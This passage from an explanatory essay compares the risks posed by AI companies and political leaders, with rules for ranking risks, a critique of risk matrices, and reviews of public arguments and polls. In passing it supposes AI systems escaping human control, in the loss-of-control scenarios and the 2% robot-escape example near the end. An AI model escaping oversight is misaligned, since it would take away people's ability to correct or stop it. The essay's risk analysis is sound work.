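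Even then, the rule is very hard to accept in its strict form. It would rank a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent dictatorship above a war that was certain to kill 5 billion people, if humanity later recovered. It also puts the cases with the weakest evidence in the top three places. A milder version, which gives permanence a large but limited weight, is a weighted sum again.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

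The fourth rule ranks each risk by its worst possible outcome and ignores how likely that outcome is. Loss of control comes first again, since it could kill all 8.2 billion people. Nuclear war comes second for someone who considers only people alive today and thinks 5 billion deaths would be worse than a dictatorship most people survive. For someone who includes later generations, permanent dictatorship could easily be worse than nuclear war, because it would harm everyone born under it. It could even be worse than extinction if the regime were cruel enough.

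This rule is most attractive when nobody knows the probabilities and precautions have few drawbacks. Its main weakness is that the result depends on how far analysts follow each chain of events. A head of state who used AI to seize power might then lose control of it, so the worst outcome of his coup is also extinction. A repressive government might likewise lose control of its surveillance systems. If analysts follow every chain that far, the rule ranks most of the cases equally.

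Here is how the ranking changes:

| Rule | Nuclear war | Repression | Loss of control | Each seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2nd | 5th | 1st | Joint 3rd |
| 40% on permanence | 4th | 5th | 1st | Joint 2nd |
| 60% on likelihood | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | Joint 4th |
| Irreversible harm first | 4th | 5th | 1st | Joint 2nd |
| Worst outcome, people alive today | 2nd | 5th | 1st | Joint 3rd |
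| Worst outcome, with future generations | 4th | 5th | 1st | Joint 2nd |

Loss of control ranks so high partly because its severe version is extinction. If the AI system instead killed a million people before engineers stopped it, loss of control would rank well below nuclear war in most rows.

### How risk matrices go wrong

Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a label such as "low", "medium" or "high". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that these grids can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Cox also showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%.

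A grid with two rows and two columns is enough to show the error. Suppose severity is "high" above 50 million deaths and likelihood is "high" above 50%. A danger that is high on both is a high risk, one that is high on only one is a medium risk, and one that is low on both is a low risk. Compare two possible wars:

| War | Chance | Deaths | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 70 million | Medium | 3.5 million |
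| B | 35% | 40 million | Low | 14 million |

War B has four times the expected deaths of war A but gets the lower rating. Both wars fit a pattern in which the chance in percentage points and the deaths in millions add up to 75, so more severe dangers are less likely. Among dangers that fit this pattern, those rated "medium" have at most 12.5 million expected deaths and those rated "low" have at least 12.5 million. The grid therefore gets nearly every comparison between a "medium" and a "low" danger backwards, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such circumstances.

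This is a serious problem for comparing leaders and AI developers, because repression is common but limited, while extinction would be total but is probably rare. Changing the labels doesn't solve it. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that dangers with the same expected loss lie along a curve, which can't line up with the straight edges of the cells. Cox proposed three modest consistency rules, such as never rating one danger "high" and another "low" when the second is bigger. Only one labelling of a three-by-three grid satisfies all three, and it rates everything in the lowest likelihood band as low risk, including a 10% chance of human extinction if the bands are equally wide.

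Narrower bands help but don't remove the problem. Wisakanto and colleagues use likelihood bands that mostly span a factor of ten, and combine them with severity to give a risk level from 0 to 9. On their grid, a 50% chance of a war that kills 4 million people gets a 9 and a 0.5% chance of human extinction gets an 8, even though the extinction risk has about 20 times as many expected deaths (41 million compared with 2 million). They do warn that a single measure for a whole AI system loses critical information, and they ask assessors to keep the individual scenarios and the reasoning behind them.

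Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's criticism on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread (*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, 2015). The more severe infections were generally rarer, as in Cox's example. A risk matrix separated the low and medium risks correctly, although its low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found reversed rankings only after they added invented infections that fitted the pattern in the real data. They concluded that matrices are still useful if they inform decisions without determining them.

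That advice is reasonable for blood banks, which can check the grid against the number of infections, but nobody can make the same check for human extinction.

### Counting the same harm twice

If an analyst includes future generations in "number affected", extinction and permanent dictatorship might affect 100 trillion people, and the 5 billion deaths in the nuclear war would round to 0 on the same scale. The number column would then mostly measure how long the harm lasts, which the permanence column already measures.

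Counting future generations twice can decide the ranking. With equal weights, the nuclear war's score falls from 6.2 to 5.0, below the 6.0 for each seizure of power. If the analyst removes the permanence column, which counts future generations a second time, and gives the other four criteria 25% each, all three score 5.0.

An analyst can count future people in the number affected, or count only people alive today and score permanence separately. An analyst who counts future people can still give permanence extra points if they think it is bad for another reason, such as the loss of a language or of art that nobody will ever make. They should say what the extra points are for, and not use them to count the same people again.

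Probabilities can also cause double counting. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it becomes permanent, and add permanent losses that happen gradually without any catastrophe. With invented figures of 2% for a catastrophe, 10% for permanence if one happens, and 0.1% for a gradual loss, the total is:

0.02 × 0.10 + 0.001 = 0.3%

Someone who mistakes this 0.3% for the chance of any catastrophe and multiplies it by 10% again will get 0.03%. This counts the chance of recovery twice and understates the danger by a factor of ten. Leaving out the gradual loss would also understate it.

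### Does anyone need a single ranking?

A government can try to prevent both nuclear war and the loss of control of AI without deciding which is worse. If both risks are far above what it would accept, their order may not affect what it does next. The table of ratings is often more useful than the ranking, because a minister can see from it that repression is certain but local, and that extinction, which would be global, is uncertain.

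Supporters of a single ranking can reply that money and political attention are limited, so a government that refuses to rank the dangers still ranks them in practice when it writes its budget. This is a strong argument for comparing the dangers carefully, but the government has to choose between policies, and the biggest danger may not be the one it can do most about.

Take the earlier example with a 1% chance of nuclear war and a 0.1% chance of extinction from AI, and suppose a government has $1 billion to spend. The effects of the money are invented:

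| | Nuclear war | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 50 million | 8.2 million |
| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | 0.1% | 5% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 50,000 | 410,000 |

The government should spend the money on AI, although nuclear war is about six times as dangerous. Suppose it then finds another $1 billion, but the cheap ways to make AI safer have run out, so more spending on AI would remove only another 0.5% of the original risk and prevent 41,000 expected deaths. The second billion should go towards preventing nuclear war. The best plan is therefore to spend on both dangers, which a ranking of the two would not show on its own.

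Cox makes a similar point about risk matrices, whose categories can't show where money would reduce risk most effectively. Sienicki and Sienicki also mention the quality of the evidence, competing risks and opportunity costs as reasons to give some scenarios more attention than others. Priorities also depend on who is choosing. An engineer at OpenAI may be able to improve a safety test but has almost no influence over a foreign dictator, while a diplomat may be in the opposite position.

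### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Name the actors and the period. "AI companies against world leaders until the end of 2036" is much clearer than "AI against politicians".
2. Compare worst cases with worst cases and ordinary years with ordinary years.
3. Define the disaster before giving its probability.
4. Use ranges, and write "unknown" where nobody knows. Don't turn "unknown" into zero.
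5. Estimate how much of the risk would remain if the actor stopped.
6. Count each death, each future generation and each chance of recovery once.
7. Choose the ranking rule and the weights before looking at the result, then check whether another reasonable choice changes the order.
8. Before deciding where to spend money or effort, work out how much each option would reduce the risk and what it would cost.

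## How is the comparison used in public argument?

People who publicly compare AI companies with political leaders usually rely on only one or two criteria. Critics of the companies emphasise that nobody elected their executives and that their products reach billions of people, while critics of the leaders emphasise their armies and their power to make laws. Few say how likely the harm is, and some compare things of different kinds, such as a technology and a person.

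### Maria Ressa on Zuckerberg and Duterte

The Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, has compared Mark Zuckerberg of Meta with Rodrigo Duterte, the president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022. She told a conference of fact-checkers in June 2024 that Duterte was out of office but "the bigger dictator is Mark Zuckerberg", partly because nobody had elected Zuckerberg (Poynter, 2024). Meta had helped to pay for the conference. Duterte's government had repeatedly prosecuted Ressa, so she had no reason to be lenient towards him.

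Meta also builds AI models, but Ressa was talking about Facebook. Her argument depends on reach, time in power and the lack of an election. About 3 billion people use Facebook, and fewer than 120 million live in the Philippines. Duterte's six-year term ended, but Zuckerberg has no term and controls most of Meta's shareholder votes.

The comparison leaves out severity. Police under Duterte acknowledged killing more than 6,000 people in his war on drugs, and human rights groups think the real toll was several times higher. If each of 6,000 deaths took away 40 years of life, the total is 240,000 lost years. Spread over 3 billion Facebook users, that comes to:

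240,000 × 525,600 minutes / 3,000,000,000 ≈ 42 minutes each

By this estimate, Facebook does as much harm as those killings if it harms the average user by the equivalent of 42 lost minutes. Ressa's ranking could therefore easily be right for someone who adds up small harms. But many people think that no number of wasted half-hours can outweigh a murder, and they would reject this calculation. Having many users also doesn't mean Facebook has many victims, since plenty of people use it mainly to see photographs of their relatives.

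The point about elections is weaker than it sounds. Filipinos elected Duterte after he promised to kill criminals, so the vote didn't protect the people he targeted. But the constitution limited him to one term, and Zuckerberg has no term limit.

Ressa also mentioned Myanmar, where UN investigators said in 2018 that Facebook had played a role in spreading hate speech and incitement against the Rohingya minority. This is a much more serious charge than wasted time, but Myanmar's army did most of the killing. To compare the two actors, we would need to know how many people would have died if Facebook had removed the posts. The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook existed, so some of the victims would probably have died anyway, though probably not all.

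### Will Bunch on how long the fight will last

In February 2026 Will Bunch asked a similar question in his Philadelphia Inquirer column *Is AI's authoritarianism a bigger threat than Trump's?* He discussed lost jobs, the electricity that data centres use and the damage to students who stop thinking for themselves, but gave only one sentence to robots taking over the world. He considered AI the bigger threat mainly because he expected the struggle against unchecked AI to continue long after people had defeated political authoritarianism in the United States and elsewhere.

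Duration matters, but Bunch's comparison isn't quite fair because it sets Trump, one man in his final term, against AI, a technology that will outlast everyone now working on it. The difference in duration largely vanishes if we compare Trump with Sam Altman, whom a board could also replace, or AI with authoritarian government, which is thousands of years old and shows no sign of disappearing.

How long people fight over something is also a poor measure of how much harm it does. Societies have argued about alcohol for centuries. Bunch himself thinks people can keep AI out of schools and make data centres use clean energy, which suggests much of the harm he describes is reversible.

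### David French on private arsenals

The columnist David French argued in the New York Times on 22 November 2026 that Americans had left instruments of destruction in private hands. RealClearPolitics links to the column under its Times title, *At the Mercy of the World's Weirdest Men* (2026). In the version that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted, French asks readers to imagine that, at the start of the Cold War, the chief executives of Lockheed, Boeing, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had total control of the nuclear arsenal and the elected government had none.

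Almost everyone would find this intolerable, even if the executives were careful and never fired a missile. The example works because it concerns who has the right to hold such power rather than how likely they are to use it. French concludes that democratic governments must control anything that could destroy their citizens. He notes that the scientists who built the bomb had no authority to use it, whereas Elon Musk and his peers can release what they build.

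The nuclear analogy assumes that AI is already like a nuclear arsenal. In 1950 nobody doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, while experts still disagree about whether an AI system could kill on that scale. Nuclear weapons also have hardly any peaceful use, but most people use AI models for everyday tasks such as writing letters or code. A government can lock up every warhead without inconveniencing anyone, but locking up AI models would take them away from these users.

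Democratic control also doesn't make a weapon safe. French grew up during the Cold War and recalls that the superpowers seemed to come close to open conflict at least once a decade. Elected presidents controlled the American arsenal throughout, and a president can still launch without anyone's agreement. French could reply that voters can replace a president and Congress could change the launch rules, while neither can dismiss Musk. That is a good reason to prefer public control, but it doesn't show that the executives are more likely to cause a catastrophe than the presidents were.

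French also criticizes the government. He calls the president the person most able to restrain the executives, and cites a Washington Post report that Trump's stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, rose from about $1 million at the end of 2024 to between $13 million and $62 million in 2026. If the person responsible for preventing a danger profits from the business that creates it, giving him control of the technology may not help much.

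### Bill Gates on nuclear weapons

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates went further than French. He said on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, that AI "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing", according to a summary reposted in *When Gates says it you’ve got to be suspicious* (seemorerocks, 2026). Elsewhere that month, he called AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near", according to *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

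Gates argues that only states have built nuclear weapons because they require rare materials, enrichment plants and a great deal of money, while an AI model can be used from anywhere and a leaked copy can spread without a factory. He fears that a few people could use a model to design a disease worse than smallpox. He also thinks a treaty on AI would be harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons, because satellites can count missile silos but can't see what a model is doing.

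Some invented numbers show why access matters so much. Suppose nine leaders have nuclear weapons and each has a 0.1% chance of using them in a given year. Suppose also that AI gives 10,000 people the ability to start a pandemic, and each has only a 0.001% chance of doing so. The chances that at least one of them acts are:

Leaders: 1 − 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.9%

Individuals: 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Each leader is 100 times as dangerous as each individual, but the individuals as a group are about ten times as likely to cause a disaster. The group figure assumes that 10,000 people could make and spread the disease. If the laboratory work is still too hard for all but 100 of them, the group's chance of causing a disaster falls to 0.1% and the leaders are the greater danger again.

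Gates's comparison doesn't hold for the worst case. He told NBC that AI could set off events that kill a billion people, as Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, reported. The Rutgers team's largest nuclear war leaves over 5 billion people without food. An AI disaster that killed a billion would have to be five times as likely as that war to have the same expected loss. In the same interview, Gates said it would be quite hard to reach 100% of humanity and didn't answer a question about whether AI could end it, according to the Italian news agency Adnkronos, in *"Può causare un miliardo di morti..."*

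He was more careful in October, when he told Vatican News that AI might be both more dangerous than nuclear weapons and more useful than nuclear energy, as the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) reported. This is one of the few public comparisons that include AI's benefits. He thought basic safety checks could remove much of the risk without noticeably slowing progress.

Gates was comparing two technologies, so his remarks don't directly rank companies and leaders. If a terrorist used an AI model to start a pandemic, the terrorist, the company that released the model and the government that let it do so would all have contributed. Gates blames both of the last two. He wants mandatory reviews of any system that could help someone start a pandemic, and rejects the voluntary measures that companies and the White House were developing, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous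 than Big Tech will admit* (2026)

### Armies, laws and money

Unlike an AI company, a president has soldiers and can order them to kill people today. *Apologies to Caligula*, a Common Dreams column very hostile to Trump, describes missile strikes that destroyed a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026 and killed 156 people. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, but the US government has not accepted responsibility. The column cites a Bloomberg report that planners had relied too heavily on outdated intelligence and on AI, particularly a targeting system from the company Palantir. The planners were rushing to identify about 1,000 targets in the first hours of the war.

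If that account is right, AI contributed to the deaths, but only because a government had gone to war and wanted targets quickly. Deadly targeting mistakes can also happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers used outdated maps. A faster system makes such mistakes more likely if it produces targets faster than people can check them, and the generals decide how much checking to do.

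Leaders can also reward or punish companies, as the US government did when it banned Anthropic from government contracts. In *Trump Is Creating a Monster Class That Will Dictate Our Fate*, Rothkopf (2026) claims that the president's favoured billionaires are gaining power over the country's future in return for loyalty to him. On this view, the executives are dangerous largely because a leader has given them power.

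Elizabeth Shackelford, a former American diplomat, thinks influence runs mainly from AI developers to political leaders. In *Ungovernable billionaires may be our biggest global threat*, published in the Miami Herald, she argues that AI feels different from earlier inventions because a few men control most of it and their money has corrupted American politics. She says outside spending on presidential campaigns rose from $574 million in 2008 to $4.5 billion in 2024. The increase is large even after inflation, but the figures cover every kind of donor, so they don't show how much influence AI executives bought.

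The events of 2026 fit neither account perfectly. Trump's refusal to support the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted is hard to explain if the billionaires control him, although some of their investors were probably relieved. Anthropic's lost contracts are a clearer sign of a leader's power over the companies, but that power depends partly on whether rivals are willing to replace a company that loses its contracts.

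Mint's *Trump is in denial about AI's danger* holds the president responsible for a different reason. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. The column calls the speech a historic blunder because Trump formally chose not to restrain AI and voters will know whom to blame if something terrible happens. This is a fair argument about who could have prevented the harm, but it leaves out the companies that built the systems.

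Trump's own argument is about the people giving the warnings, and it is weak because someone who was wrong about the climate could still be right about AI. He also misdescribed the climate warning. The 12-year figure comes from a 2018 UN report on how fast the world had to cut emissions by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. The report didn't predict that everyone would be dead by then.

### Should anyone hold this much power?

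Some people reject the choice between companies and leaders. Altman told the UN Security Council that no person, company or country should be able to impose its worldview with AI. His reason was that a company or country that thinks only it can be trusted with the technology can "use that belief to justify almost anything else", as The New Republic reported.

Altman judges a dictator and OpenAI by the same criterion, the concentration of power, so he doesn't have to guess which would behave worse. But he doesn't explain what would stop a company from gaining such power, and OpenAI is one of the few that might gain it. A listener could accept his principle and conclude that governments should break up OpenAI.

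Amodei similarly told CBS he was worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and he suggested some form of joint oversight by several elected governments, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. These remarks are slightly more critical of companies than his list of the likeliest abusers, which ranks states above companies.

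Obsolete replies that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build such machines at all. It argues that the companies have already made that decision and invite the public to comment only on the details. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* similarly objects to giving private companies so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes extinction. Neither objection depends on the probability of extinction, so evidence that the risk is low wouldn't answer them, and they can't show how dangerous the companies are.

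### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer thinks that AI executives exaggerate the risks of AI, sometimes deliberately and sometimes unknowingly, although he considers the underlying risks real. In an essay for GZERO Media, he points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a product powerful enough to end the world sounds like a good investment. He adds that both companies were struggling to finance and build enough data centres, so a slowdown might suit them. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also argues that such warnings make AI more attractive to investors, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity.

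Gates described the opposite incentive in his August interview with the New York Times. He said executives were much more worried in private than in public, and told each other to keep quiet because voicing their worries would make it harder to raise the next trillion dollars. The journalist Jonathan Cook, a critic of the industry, also doubts the hype theory. He argues that the companies tried to keep their trouble controlling AI out of the news and lobbied hard against the laws that such stories make more likely. He thinks they spoke up to avoid outside regulation and to keep worried researchers from leaving.

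Share prices don't show what effect the September warnings had, because many other things influence them. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) reports that AI stocks fell in the days around the warnings, which suggests that the warnings frightened investors. But a column in Common Dreams reported that Anthropic later completed the largest stock market flotation in history, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. One of the warnings, that Anthropic's work could pose existential risks to humanity, appeared in a leaked prospectus for the flotation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). American companies have to tell investors about serious risks, and can face lawsuits if they don't, so that warning may be mostly the work of lawyers.

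Some of the warnings are much older than the flotation. In 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark reflects badly on the company, but it wasn't part of a plan to sell shares in 2026.

When someone asked Jacob Coxon how AI would kill everyone, Coxon mentioned a new virus or attacks on critical infrastructure. Bremmer also argues that these are "crisis risks", meaning events that could cause panic and some deaths but wouldn't end civilisation. He is right that Coxon's answer doesn't explain how everyone would die. But "crisis" seems too mild a word for a new virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

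His own examples suggest that the risk comes from governments. He reports that Anthropic had recently disclosed that Iran used the company's AI to attack American ships, that China used it to watch the Uyghur minority, and that military researchers tried to use it to develop bioweapons. These are cases of states misusing a company's product, so a reader could reasonably fear both political leaders and AI developers.

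### Does it distract from present harms?

Natasha Lennard of The Intercept thinks it doesn't matter whether the executives believe their warnings, because talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid discussing harm that AI already does, including its use in war. She finds the timing suspicious, since the warnings came just as Americans of different political views were turning against data centres, and as parents and schools were trying to keep AI out of classrooms. The Los Angeles Times column makes much the same complaint, citing pollution and lost jobs.

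The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this claim in 2025, in three online experiments with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, while others read about its present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers.

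People who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which is evidence against the idea that new fears displace old ones. Participants were also generally more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had seen.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. But reading a few headlines in an experiment is very different from watching months of television coverage, and Lennard's complaint is mostly about what powerful people discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Although voters can worry about two things at once, a committee with little free time may have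 to choose between discussing superintelligence and discussing data centres.

Testing that version would mean tracking what legislators and funders do, for example whether they drop bills on job discrimination after a burst of warnings about extinction. The EU's AI Act covers both job screening and the most advanced models, which shows that legislators don't have to drop one issue to address the other. The distraction could also affect the comparison with leaders, because a government facing criticism over an air strike might prefer to discuss AI that doesn't exist yet.

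### Why some dangers feel worse than others

People don't judge dangers by expected deaths alone. Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new, controllable and frightening they were. Two factors explained most of the differences in the ratings. Hazards scored high on "dread" if they seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair to the people exposed to them, and high on "unknown" if they were new, hard to observe or slow to do harm.

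In one of these studies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power first among 30 risks, but experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed per year, while the public's depended much more on dread. The more people dreaded something, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

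Superintelligent AI would presumably score very high on both factors, because it is new, nobody can see inside it and it might kill everyone. Nuclear war is just as dreadful but much more familiar. A second column in Common Dreams says that nuclear war was Americans' greatest worry in 1985 but is not among their top concerns this year, even though almost half of them think one is likely in the next decade. Some of the drop in worry is reasonable, because the world has far fewer warheads than in 1985. But people may also discuss nuclear war less because they have lived with the danger for 80 years.

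Slovic noticed that a small accident can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it led to much stricter rules and helped turn Americans against nuclear power. The attack on Hugging Face has played a similar role in the debate over AI. War produces fewer such signs, because most people already know what an army can do.

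People can judge risks this way without being irrational. Slovic thought ordinary people considered things that a count of annual deaths leaves out, such as whether those at risk had a choice. Counting only past deaths would also be a bad way to judge AI, since the worst harms it could cause haven't happened. But people who find AI companies more frightening than presidents may do so partly because presidents are familiar.

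### What the polls say

Polls show that many Americans worry about AI, but they are less useful for deciding which actor people fear more. These are four of them:

| Poll | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| Harvard students, 2024 | 273 undergraduates | About 40% agreed with the same statement |
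| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly; 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively |
| Heatmap, August 2026 | US public | 75% opposed new data centres in their communities |

The first two come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which warns against comparing them directly because they differ in date and population. The statement puts AI alongside nuclear war but does not rank them. People could agree with it whether they think AI has a 0.1% or a 50% chance of killing everyone.

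The Pew poll is the closest to a comparison of the two actors, and its three-point gap doesn't support the idea that Americans trust one much more than the other. The questions also concern different jobs, so a person might trust a company to build AI but not trust the government to regulate it, or might trust neither. Pew carried out the poll two years before the hacking incidents and warnings of 2026, and opinions may have changed a good deal since.

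Opposition to data centres is even harder to interpret. A family might object to one because of extinction risk, electricity bills, noise or dislike of Elon Musk. French suggests that people attack data centres because they are the only part of AI that ordinary citizens can reach. This is plausible, but it can't be inferred from the percentage.

### Three recurring errors

Many of these arguments compare one side's worst case with the other side's typical case. Gates's remark that AI makes nuclear weapons look like nothing sounds right if we compare a future AI pandemic with the years since 1945, in which nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war, but not if we compare the pandemic with a full nuclear war. Bremmer makes the opposite mistake when he reminds readers that people once panicked about printing, radio and television. Those are typical inventions, and people who fear AI think it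 is an exceptional one. His examples also leave out the atomic bomb, which would make the comparison with past panics less reassuring.

Others present a possible outcome as certain. The *Common Dreams* column on nuclear worries says a global nuclear war would end life on the planet. Such a war would kill an appalling number of people, but some would probably survive even if every warhead were used. The column also presents Evan Hubinger's personal estimate of the extinction risk from AI as an unqualified statement that the chances are not near zero.

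Reassuring claims can go wrong in the same way. The Los Angeles Times column says flatly that AI is not about to wipe out humanity. It relies on Michael Vermeer of RAND, who calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions nobody can test. If he is right, a confident denial is untestable too. His team also concluded that AI could possibly cause extinction, though with immense difficulty. In 1960 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn calculated that a nuclear war could kill as many as 160 million Americans, but assured readers that most survivors could lead normal and happy lives. He wrote this more than 20 years before scientists realised that soot from burning cities might cause a worldwide famine.

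The third error is to use one actor's danger to excuse another's. French quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in September that if there were going to be killer robots, he would prefer American ones to Chinese ones. Many Americans would share that preference. But it assumes that somebody will build the robots, which is the decision that people who want a treaty are trying to change. It also does nothing to make the American robots safe. If each country's robots had a 2% chance of escaping control, and the two risks were independent, building both would raise the chance of at least one escape to:

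1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

Cruz's argument would be good if American robots prevented Chinese robots from doing harm, but he would then need to explain how.

Companies and governments can each excuse their own conduct by pointing to the danger posed by the other. An executive can say that a reckless president would take over any technology the company declined to build, and a president can say that he needs unlimited power over AI because the executives are unelected. Each may be right about the other, but that doesn't excuse what either does. For example, the police shootings under Duterte and Facebook's conduct in Myanmar don't excuse each other.
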